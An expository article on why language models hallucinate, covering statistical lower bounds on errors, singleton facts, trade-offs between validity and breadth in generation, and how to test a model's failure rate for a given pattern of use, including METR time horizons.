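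| err | The probability that the model generates an error | 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9% |
| err_iiv | The error rate in the judging task ("is it valid") | 10% |
| T | The texts that the model generates with a probability above 1/\|E\| | The 500 true statements about well-known people |
| δ | The difference between p̂(T) and p(T), ignoring the sign | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

The model gives each true statement about a well-known person a probability of 0.8/500, far above the threshold of 1/364,000. It spreads the other 20% over 500 × 365 statements, all below the threshold. In the judging task, it therefore rejects every statement about an obscure person, including the true ones. A true statement about an obscure person comes up with probability 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, because the coin must land heads and the person must be obscure. The bound is then 0.2 − 1/364 − 0, or 19.7%, just below the true error rate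 of 19.9%.

The proof has separate cases for texts above and below the threshold. The misjudged texts above it are errors, each with a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the judging task. The model generates each one with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so these texts contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are valid ones to which the model assigns a low probability. Twice their contribution to err_iiv equals the share of the training source that lies below the threshold. The share of the model's output there differs from this by at most δ. Very little of that output can be valid, because at most |V| valid texts lie below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

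### How a model can escape the bound

The quantity δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model generates the texts it favours with how often those texts occur in the source. This differs from the calibration of the probabilities a model states for its claims. For example, a system could refuse to name any obscure person's birthday and still correctly report that each date has about one chance in 365.

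Suppose the birthday model stops writing about obscure people and covers only the 500 whose birthdays it knows. It then avoids all errors by no longer imitating its source. Its favoured texts make up 100% of its output but only 80% of the source, so δ rises from 0 to 0.2 and the bound drops below zero.

Kalai and colleagues explain why the main stage of training discourages a large δ. The training objective, called cross-entropy, is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the source. If we multiply the model's probabilities for all texts above the threshold by a factor s and then rescale all probabilities to total 1, the slope of the objective at s = 1 has size δ. If δ isn't zero, a slight change in s lowers the objective, so training hasn't reached a minimum. A flexible model that has finished this stage should therefore have a small δ, which makes errors a result of doing the prediction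 task well.

Later training optimizes for other objectives and can raise δ. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that those tests measured confidence in listed answers, which isn't quite the quantity in the theorem.

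A high err_iiv can also come from a poor model, even when the facts are easy to learn. Kalai and colleagues use the example of trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after either one, and the same is true of "his mind". If the two openings are equally common and these are the only possible endings, the model is wrong half the time.

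Better models remove errors such as miscounting letters. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. More capable models still cannot work out an obscure person's birthday, because there is no pattern from which to infer it.

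### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala found a way to estimate the error rate for facts without a pattern, using only the training data. Their result, first posted in 2023, relies on a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Given a random sample, the method estimates the probability that the next item will be one not in the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

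This works because an item removed from the sample would be new to the rest exactly when it occurred only once. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who appear once, then 20% of the mentions would be new to the rest, so about 20% of future mentions should concern people whom the sample doesn't include.

A calibrated model assigns these unseen facts roughly the same total probability as they have in the source, about 20%. It has no basis for separating true birthdays from false ones, and each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false birthdays. This is why, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The errors needn't be about the people whose birthdays appear once, since the model may have memorised those. The share of facts seen once is used to estimate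 how much the model never saw.

The original theorem covered text that a model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extend it to questions and to training data that contain replies of "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, which chance has picked from a set of possible answers, independently of all other questions. With N training examples and a share sr of them that are the only answered example of their question, the model's error rate satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

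err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for birthdays, and the 2 appears because both the correct date and "I don't know" are valid. The third term, which allows for chance in the sample, is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and about 1.5 for 100 million. With sr = 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum for birthdays is about 18%. The figure of 20% applies to very large datasets.

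The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this from the fact that the trained model cannot depend on the answers to questions it has never seen. One can therefore treat those answers as chosen at random after training. The model's expected error rate in the judging task is then exactly one half for each unseen question, whatever its verdicts on the possible dates. The earlier theorem doubles this rate, which gives the full probability of the unseen facts.

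The supplement also describes a calibrated procedure whose error rate is close to the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it answers "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is at most slightly above sr, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in this setting. The procedure also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model copies how often the source abstains but still guesses on the other unseen questions.

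The lower bound on errors depends on the singleton rate (sr), the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Texts mention national capitals many times, so sr is near zero and the theorem does not imply errors about them. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings contain many details that appear nowhere else, so sr and the bound are higher for those details.

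Invented references to books and articles don't fit this explanation. Kalai and Vempala note that authors and libraries list even uncited papers in several places, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. A system could avoid many of these errors by consulting a database of titles.

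### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between hallucination and monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in training. They used bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it and are small enough to control completely. The facts were film records with six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They copied each record a random number of times and varied the distribution of these numbers to change the share of monofacts. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000, and any generated record that didn't match a true one counted as a hallucination.

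As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%, which supports the predicted direction. The hallucination rate was well below the share of monofacts. The theorem allows this because it subtracts miscalibration from that share, and miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns didn't strictly check the inequality, and the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data. The experiment therefore doesn't justify using the share of monofacts to predict a particular model's error rate.

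They also tested the other term in the bound by deliberately making models miscalibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. They also report a positive link between monofacts and hallucination in larger language models that they trained further on invented biographies. These findings are evidence against the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data, since repetition can make a model more likely to output facts it has learned well.

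The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, so they probably reviewed the test too. That doesn't invalidate the measurements, but a replication by other researchers on models trained from scratch on ordinary text would be stronger evidence.

### The dispute over "inevitable"

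Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models in the real world. Kalai and colleagues reject this and limit the claim to base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it returns "I don't know" for everything else, so it never outputs a falsehood. Because it doesn't imitate ordinary text, its δ is large and the statistical bound doesn't apply.

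The diagonal theorem doesn't exclude this system either. By the reasoning of Xu and colleagues, a program that works out a sum it has never seen must be wrong under some possible truth, such as one in which 3 + 8 isn't 11. But the calculator's builders programmed in the rules of addition instead of leaving it to infer them from examples. Xu and colleagues allow for outside information of this kind, so the two sides disagree more about the word "inevitable" than about the mathematics. Although no learner can be right under every possible truth, a system can be right about a subject whose rules or facts its builders have supplied.

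A model can also avoid errors on tasks that are too hard to compute by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key. No feasible program can do this reliably if the encryption is good, but "I don't know" is still a valid reply.

Most deployed assistants have had later training that could teach them to decline to answer, but they still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion. The researchers attribute much of this guessing to tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which leads developers to prefer models that guess. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the view that hallucination can be fixed. Their proofs don't depend on that view, but their claim that better scoring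 would largely fix the problem is a prediction about what developers will do.

A database or calculator avoids errors by answering only a narrow range of questions. An assistant that takes questions its builders didn't foresee has to distinguish what it has learned from what sounds right. If a person's birthday appeared only once in the training data, in an obituary, the correct answer and a plausible guess would differ only in the date.

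## Why producing new statements brings false ones

A model that only repeated its training text would be exactly as accurate as that text. People mostly want more, such as an answer nobody has written down before. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the errors that result. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that its output is a statement absent from its training data. They prove that, for facts nobody could infer from that data, nearly all of this probability is likely to fall on false statements.

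### From innovation to hallucination

This argument uses the setting in which Kalai and Vempala related a calibrated model's errors to the facts missing from its training data. The set of possible statements is finite, and the training data are a sample of the true ones. Let U be the set of statements that didn't appear in the sample, H the set of false statements, and g(y) the probability that the trained model outputs statement y. The innovation rate g(U) is the sum of g(y) over U, and the hallucination rate g(H) is the sum over H. Every false statement is in U, because the training data contain none. So g(H) is at most g(U), and a model that outputs only statements from its training data never hallucinates.

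The other direction assumes that true statements are rare, with at most K in total, and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since at most K of the |U| unseen statements can be true, each is true with probability at most K/|U|. If the model gives nonzero probability to an unseen statement, that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, in which case the model hallucinates.

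In the earlier birthday example, the training text lacked the birthdays of 500 of the 1,000 people, so 364,500 of the 365,000 possible statements are unseen, and K/|U| is about 0.27%. Suppose a model puts 10% of its probability on claims about the 500 missing people, of which 1 in 365 is true. It can spread the 10% evenly over all the dates or put it all on one claim, a choice Das and Srivastava describe as "scatter or spike". If it spreads the 10% evenly, 9.97% of its output is false. If it puts the 10% on one claim, either all of that 10% is false, with probability 364/365, or none of it is, so the average is also 9.97%.

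They also prove a bound on the rate. For any δ between K/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

With δ = 5%, at least 9.4% of the example model's output is false. This minimum is slightly too high because birthdays don't quite fit the second assumption. A text that gives Ann's birthday rules out the other 364 dates for her, so a claim about someone whose birthday is missing from the texts is about twice as likely to be true as the average unseen claim. Das and Srivastava account for this by replacing K/|U| with rK/|U|, where r is the largest allowed ratio between any unseen statement's chance of being true and the average. With r = 2, the minimum drops to 8.9%.

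The size of the training set doesn't appear in Das and Srivastava's bound. Kalai and Vempala's bound, which used the same two assumptions, weakened as the training set grew. In the birthday example it would guarantee nothing beyond about 364 training examples, which left open whether enough data might remove the errors. Kalai and Vempala could rule this out only by adding a third assumption, which Das and Srivastava don't need. If the training text grew to cover 900 of the 1,000 people and the model still put 10% of its output on claims about the other 100, almost all of that 10% would still be false. More data helps only if the model then puts more of its probability on statements it has seen.

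Giving up calibration doesn't help either, unless it lowers the innovation rate. Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by repeating training examples, probably because the resulting miscalibration lowered that rate.

Das and Srivastava's own experiments are small. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They counted a generated text as an innovation if it wasn't in the training set and as a hallucination if a judge decided it couldn't be a review. The judges were the researchers themselves and four language models, and for each judge the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate. But the judges were assessing whether a text read like a review, and simple models often write gibberish. A modern language model's new sentences nearly always read well, so these results are weak evidence about how often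 those sentences are false. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship extends to modern models.

### Unseen facts that someone can work out

The statement 418,207 + 365,911 = 784,118 probably appears in no training text, but a calculator can answer this and other unseen sums without error because the rules of addition determine the total. Two numbers of up to six digits have about two million possible totals. If all of them were equally likely, a model answering such questions would almost always be wrong. To cover addition, where only one total is right, r would have to be about two million. Then rK/|U| is about 1, and the guaranteed minimum disappears.

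Kalai and Vempala call facts like birthdays arbitrary and facts like 572 < 120523 systematic, and they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts. A theorem that follows from known axioms is also systematic, even if nobody has stated it before. But its proof may be very hard to find, and a model that can't find it may guess. How often the model then errs depends on how well it reasons, and neither bound accounts for that.

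Many questions lie between these cases. Without the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the expected hallucination rate is

Σ g(y) · (1 − P(y is true | training data)), summed over all y in U.

Suppose a model infers people's first languages from their birthplaces, and each inference is 90% likely to be right. At an innovation rate of 10%, about 1% of its output is then false, compared with 9.97% for the birthdays and none for the sums. The error rate therefore depends on both the innovation rate and how much the available evidence reveals about the new statements.

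Summaries are a favourable case because the source document determines whether each sentence is accurate, even if every sentence is new. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that summaries must contain errors, since a system that can check its sentences against the source can discard the wrong ones.

### Generation in the limit

Other theorists have asked whether a generator can eventually stop making errors, and what it must give up to do so. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models this as a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A language in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements of some kind. Both players know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and shows its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually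 includes every string. After each example, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary hasn't yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether its output was valid. The algorithm succeeds if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to the target language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. At step t, it takes the first t candidates and drops any that don't contain every example so far. It keeps each remaining candidate that lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that also contains those examples. It then outputs the first unshown string of the last candidate it has kept.

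The table uses numbers instead of strings. The first four sets in the list are all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. The target is the even numbers.

| Step | New example | Last candidate kept | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | All positive whole numbers | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | Multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 8 | Even numbers | 2 | Yes |
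| 4 | 16 | Multiples of 4 | 4 | Yes |

The early errors resemble hallucinations because 1 and 3 fit a candidate that agrees with every example so far. The example 8 then eliminates the multiples of 3. In general, if a candidate listed before the target doesn't contain the whole target, the adversary must eventually show a string that eliminates it. Once all such candidates are eliminated, the algorithm always keeps the target, and any candidate it keeps from further down the list lies inside the target. Its outputs are then valid, although it never determines which candidate is the target or when its errors have stopped.

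At step 4 the algorithm is already narrower than it needs to be, because it outputs only multiples of 4 when any even number would do. Seeing an example such as 2 would correct this, but an infinite list can always contain another, even narrower candidate that fits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their algorithm may end up in an ever thinner part of the target. They left open whether every successful algorithm has to give up breadth, meaning the range of valid outputs it can produce.

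### Why validity and breadth conflict

Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. An algorithm that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen makes no errors, but it never produces the smaller numbers.

A more ambitious generator would aim for full breadth, meaning that its range, the set of outputs it might produce, eventually matches the unseen part of the target exactly. The adversary can prevent this. It begins as if the target were the integers from 0 upwards and waits until the generator's range matches the unseen part of that set, which must happen at some point because that set might really be the target. Then the adversary shows −1 and continues as if the target began there. Once the generator has adjusted, the adversary shows −2, and so on. Over the whole game the adversary shows every integer, so the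 target is the set of all integers, yet the generator's range was too small infinitely often. A generator that included the negative numbers from the start would have been wrong if the target had begun at 0.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict extends to every list of candidates for which no algorithm can reliably identify the target from examples. Results by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, from 1967 onwards, show that most interesting lists are of this kind. For these lists, no generator can achieve both validity and full breadth if a program can decide whether a given string is one of its possible outputs. Every system that writes one token at a time meets this condition. The proof shows that if such a generator had both properties, one could identify the target by comparing the generator's possible outputs with the candidates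 until only the right one remained.

The impossibility result also holds when the examples are drawn at random from the target rather than chosen by a malicious opponent. Generation without breadth is easier, and with random examples its probability of failure falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. Kalavasis and colleagues report that later work has extended the impossibility result beyond their original class of generators.

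### How much breadth a valid generator can keep

Full breadth is demanding because the generator must be able to produce every unseen valid string at a single moment. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) instead count what a generator outputs over the whole game. One way is to put the target's strings in a fixed order and track the share of the first n that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. In earlier work, they proved that one generator can guarantee a share of 1/2 for every target on any list while making only finitely many errors.

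No generator can guarantee more than half of the target's strings, because strings that the adversary shows first don't count, and the adversary can show every second string first even if the generator knows the target. If the generator produces nine outputs per example, the limit rises to 9/10. The limit therefore comes from the scoring, and by this measure a generator loses no breadth by producing only valid strings.

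But an average over the whole target can hide large gaps, since a system might write well about most subjects and never produce anything about some of them. In their new results, Kleinberg and Wei study the share a generator covers in every sufficiently large region. For strings arranged along a line, they calculate the best possible guarantee by dividing the target into layers. Each layer holds the strings that belong to one candidate but not to the next narrower one. These strings become safer to generate only after the adversary shows one of them, which eliminates the narrower candidate. The generator can't claim that string, and if the two sides then take turns, the generator gets half the layer, rounded down.

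In a region of 12 strings, the generator gets six if they all belong to one layer, five if the layers hold 5, 4 and 3 strings, and none if each string has its own layer. Depending on the list and the target, the best guaranteed local share can be any value from 0 to 1/2. On a line, a single generator achieves the best value for every target. In two or more dimensions this can be impossible. A generator that does best for one target must then do worse for another, so its designer has to decide which targets matter most. The higher-dimensional case is closer to practice, because language models represent text as vectors with many dimensions.

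Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, relax validity instead and let the generator keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. In one example, they use an infinite tree in which every node has two children. A node at depth d holds d strings, and the target is all the strings along one endless path from the root. Once the adversary shows one string from a node, the generator can safely output the others there. When they run out, the generator must guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can make every guess wrong. The first 100 nodes on the path hold 5,050 strings, so the generator can limit itself to 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or about 2%. In 500,500 steps, it can limit itself to 1,000 errors, or 0.2%. The error rate approaches zero, but no algorithm can guarantee that the errors stop.

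For every rate between 0 and 1, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages on which that is the lowest achievable error rate. They also prove that such collections exist for every level of breadth up to 1/2. All of these collections are too large to put in a list, even an infinite one. If each language must have a program that can recognise its valid strings, the languages can be listed, because programs can be listed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm then makes only finitely many errors, though there may be no way to know in advance how many.

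### Prompts, feedback and checks

In the basic game the generator can choose a safe subject, but a user's question removes that choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, which the algorithm has to continue into a valid string. The simplest version requires every prompt to have arbitrarily long valid continuations in every candidate language, a condition that a question with one short answer doesn't meet. They can weaken this requirement to a single valid continuation, but only if the algorithm can answer some harder questions about the candidate languages.

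Prompts also make it harder to say how many examples are enough. Suppose two candidates both contain every string that starts with the letter a. One also contains the odd-length strings that start with b, and the other contains the even-length ones. If the algorithm has seen only strings that start with a, however many, it has to guess when the prompt is b, because it isn't allowed to abstain.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every list of candidates if it also sees invalid strings marked as invalid. In the example with the integers, learning that −1 is invalid would immediately show that the target isn't the set of all integers. They take the result as theoretical support for correcting models with human feedback after the main stage of training. The theorem applies as the number of labelled examples grows without limit, so it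 doesn't give an error rate for a model that people have corrected a few thousand times.

Giving a model documents to consult does not necessarily exempt it from Das and Srivastava's bound. They suggest treating those documents as part of the training data. A system that makes statements found in neither the documents nor the original training data is still innovating, and the bound applies to it if those statements are arbitrary.

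The theorems also omit any step that checks outputs and discards false ones. With a sound checker, a system can produce new statements freely and still return only true ones. The checker's usefulness depends on the kind of fact. A clerk with a complete register of births could check the birthday model's claims, but would reject 364 out of every 365 claims about the missing people and could have read the dates from the register instead. Checking a proof requires the axioms and the rules of inference, but no record of the theorem, so a checker can verify theorems that are not already on record.

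## Testing how often the system fails

The theorems about hallucination set lower limits on errors under idealised conditions, but finding a particular product's failure rate for its users requires measurement. Software engineers have long measured failure rates for ordinary programs. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that their definitions also suit language models, although each step of the measurement becomes harder.

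### What a reliability claim has to state

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, for a given pattern of use. A benchmark score instead describes past results on a fixed set of test tasks that the benchmark's designers chose.

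Zhao uses an invented customer-support assistant to show what else a claim needs. The assistant reads billing records and policy documents but can't change an account. The company will accept a version only if it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure, such as giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account data or reporting a dispute as resolved when it isn't.

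A single test is a whole conversation, which ends when the assistant answers, passes the customer to a person or reaches a length limit, or when the customer gives up. The company must decide which of these endings count as failures. If passing the customer to a person never counts, an assistant that always does so has a perfect record. The company must also choose who judges the conversations and test one fixed version of the system, including the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves and any filters.

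The tester then draws conversations at random from the operational profile, runs them, counts the failures and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. In Zhao's example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would produce these figures. The company can't accept the assistant, because a true rate above 2.5% remains plausible, but it hasn't shown that the assistant is too unreliable either. A test with 26 failures in 1,450 conversations, also a rate of 1.8%, would bring the bound just below 2.5%.

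Zhao presents the full procedure as a research programme that nobody has yet validated end to end. The statistics for the simple case are old and well understood.

### Failure probability per request

Let P(x) be the probability that the next request is x, and let O(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability per request is

Σ P(x) · O(x), summed over all possible requests x.

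The probabilities P(x) make up the operational profile. Zhao takes the formula from the testing of safety equipment and assumes that the same input always produces the same response. A language model may fail on x in one run and succeed in the next, so O(x) becomes the probability of failure on x. The table applies the formula to two groups of customers and a benchmark, with invented numbers.

| Type of request | Probability of failure | Share among private customers | Share among business customers | Share in the benchmark |
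|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a charge | 0.4% | 75% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Apply the refund rules | 2.5% | 20% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Dispute a foreign charge | 20% | 5% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Failure probability per request | | 1.8% | 4.95% | 7.6% |

Business customers encounter failures almost three times as often as private customers, even though both use the same assistant. The benchmark doesn't represent either group, because its designers included the same number of requests of each type.

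Zhao cites real scores that show a similar effect. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in one reading test and 55.2% in another. A user should expect about 87% correct answers if nine in ten of their questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, and about 59% if the mix is reversed.

Operators can estimate a profile from logs of past requests, but logs contain few examples of rare requests, and a new product has no logs. If the company doesn't know which kind of customer it will attract, it can safely claim only the higher failure rate.

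### Hunting for faults and testing for acceptance

Many tests are meant to expose faults rather than imitate actual use. In debug testing, developers concentrate on hard or suspicious inputs and repair the faults they find. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use, to check whether it fails rarely enough. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner does badly, and acceptance testing to a driving test.

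The number of faults found in debug testing doesn't show how often a system fails, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, Edward Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Across 5,000 installations, such a fault would cause about one failure a year. By Zhao's calculation, repairing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year on one installation, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

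A developer may collect a hundred prompts that make a language model state falsehoods, and train the model until none of them do. If users almost never send such prompts, they will notice no improvement. For the same reason, a model with a long list of known faults can be more reliable in use than one with a short list.

Testers can serve both purposes if they know how often each type of request occurs. In the table, foreign charges make up 5% of private customers' requests but cause 1 percentage point of the 1.8% failure rate. A tester could devote half the tests to foreign charges and then give each of those results a tenth of the normal weight, since 5% is a tenth of 50%. The estimate would still describe actual use, but it would draw on more tests of the requests that cause most failures. Weighting can't make up for types of request that the tester left out.

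### How many tests are enough

If a system fails with probability r on each request, it passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is at most r, the tester needs n large enough to make this probability 5% or less:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If one test fails, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure, nr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, and the factor rises to about 4.7. The table gives the number of tests needed for 95% confidence.

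| Failures in the test | Factor | Tests for at most 1 in 100 | Tests for at most 1 in 1,000 | Tests for at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose she runs 3,000 tests, sees one failure, and only then extends the test to 4,700. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand requests can now pass either the original test or the extended one. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.7%, so her claim no longer has 95% confidence. She also can't repair the fault and still count the earlier successes, because they came from a different version of the system.

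A system also has to be much better than the limit to pass dependably. One that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 3,000 tests. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must fail no more than about once in 28,000 requests.

Even when tests support a limit on the failure rate, that limit may be weaker than it sounds. A system that fails on one request in a thousand has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of handling the next thousand without a failure.

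All of this assumes that the tests are independent. Running 300 requests ten times each produces 3,000 results, but if the system always succeeds or always fails on a given request, they contain no more information than 300 tests. Conversations also resemble each other when they involve the same customer or the same service outage. For groups of m related tests with a correlation of ρ within each group, a common approximation for the number of independent tests they are worth is

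n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

So 2,000 responses to 100 customers, 20 for each, are worth about 417 independent ones if ρ is 0.2.

### Failure rates too low to test

The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. By the rule of 3/r, supporting such a claim by testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000.

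Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that this makes it infeasible to establish the reliability of life-critical software by statistical testing. They also argued that combining separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem. If three programs each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and testing whether failures are independent enough to achieve that rate takes as long as testing the combined system. The same objection applies to combining several language models, especially if they were trained on largely the same text.

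Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*. Their Bayesian argument starts with an initial belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who initially considers every failure rate equally likely, and then sees n tests without a failure, should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) to the next n tests all passing. That is only slightly more than one half, so a record of success supports confidence only over a future about as long as the record.

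One part of this argument is weaker for language models, because copies of a model can answer requests in parallel much more cheaply than aircraft can fly. A large company can afford to generate the three million answers needed to support a claim of at most one failure in a million. Judging them is harder, because an expert who needs five minutes for each answer would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. An automatic judge would solve this only if its own errors were rarer than the failures it was looking for. But an operator with such a judge could check every answer in actual use, which would be better than estimating how often the answers are wrong.

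Later research has focused on combining tests with other evidence, and Zhao includes these conservative Bayesian methods among the candidates for language models. Suppose a proof of a program's design makes it 90% likely that the program never fails, but if it does fail, nobody knows how large its failure rate p is. After n successful tests, the probability that it fails on the next request is at most

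(0.1/0.9) · p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The term p(1 − p)ⁿ can't exceed about 1/(2.72n) for any p. After 3,000 successful tests, the probability of failure on the next request is therefore at most about 1 in 73,000. For the observer who initially considered every failure rate equally likely, it is about 1 in 3,000.

The improvement comes entirely from the initial 90%, which needs its own justification. Engineers may be able to justify it for a small program with a proof. Nobody has grounds for thinking it 90% likely that a language model never fails on open questions, so the 1993 argument still applies in that case. It does not rule out more modest claims, such as one failure in a thousand requests.

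### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

Public discussion of AI progress often relies on a much lower standard of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of completing it drops to a given level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the probability of success to task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve reaches those probabilities.

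Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both values from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

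At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6 seems about twice as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at 80% it seems less capable. The measurements are too imprecise to establish which model is ahead. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". The upper end of the measurement is especially uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

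Many uses require a success rate above 80%. The critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% standard doesn't address reliable performance at all and that METR has no data for 95% or 99% (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, so METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same.

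A similar trend would still leave a large gap. Reading the fitted curves at 99% gives a time horizon of about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6 and 3.4 minutes for Mythos Preview. These values are rough extrapolations, and there is evidence against the shape of the curve in this range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do two-minute tasks needs little improvement to do half-hour ones.

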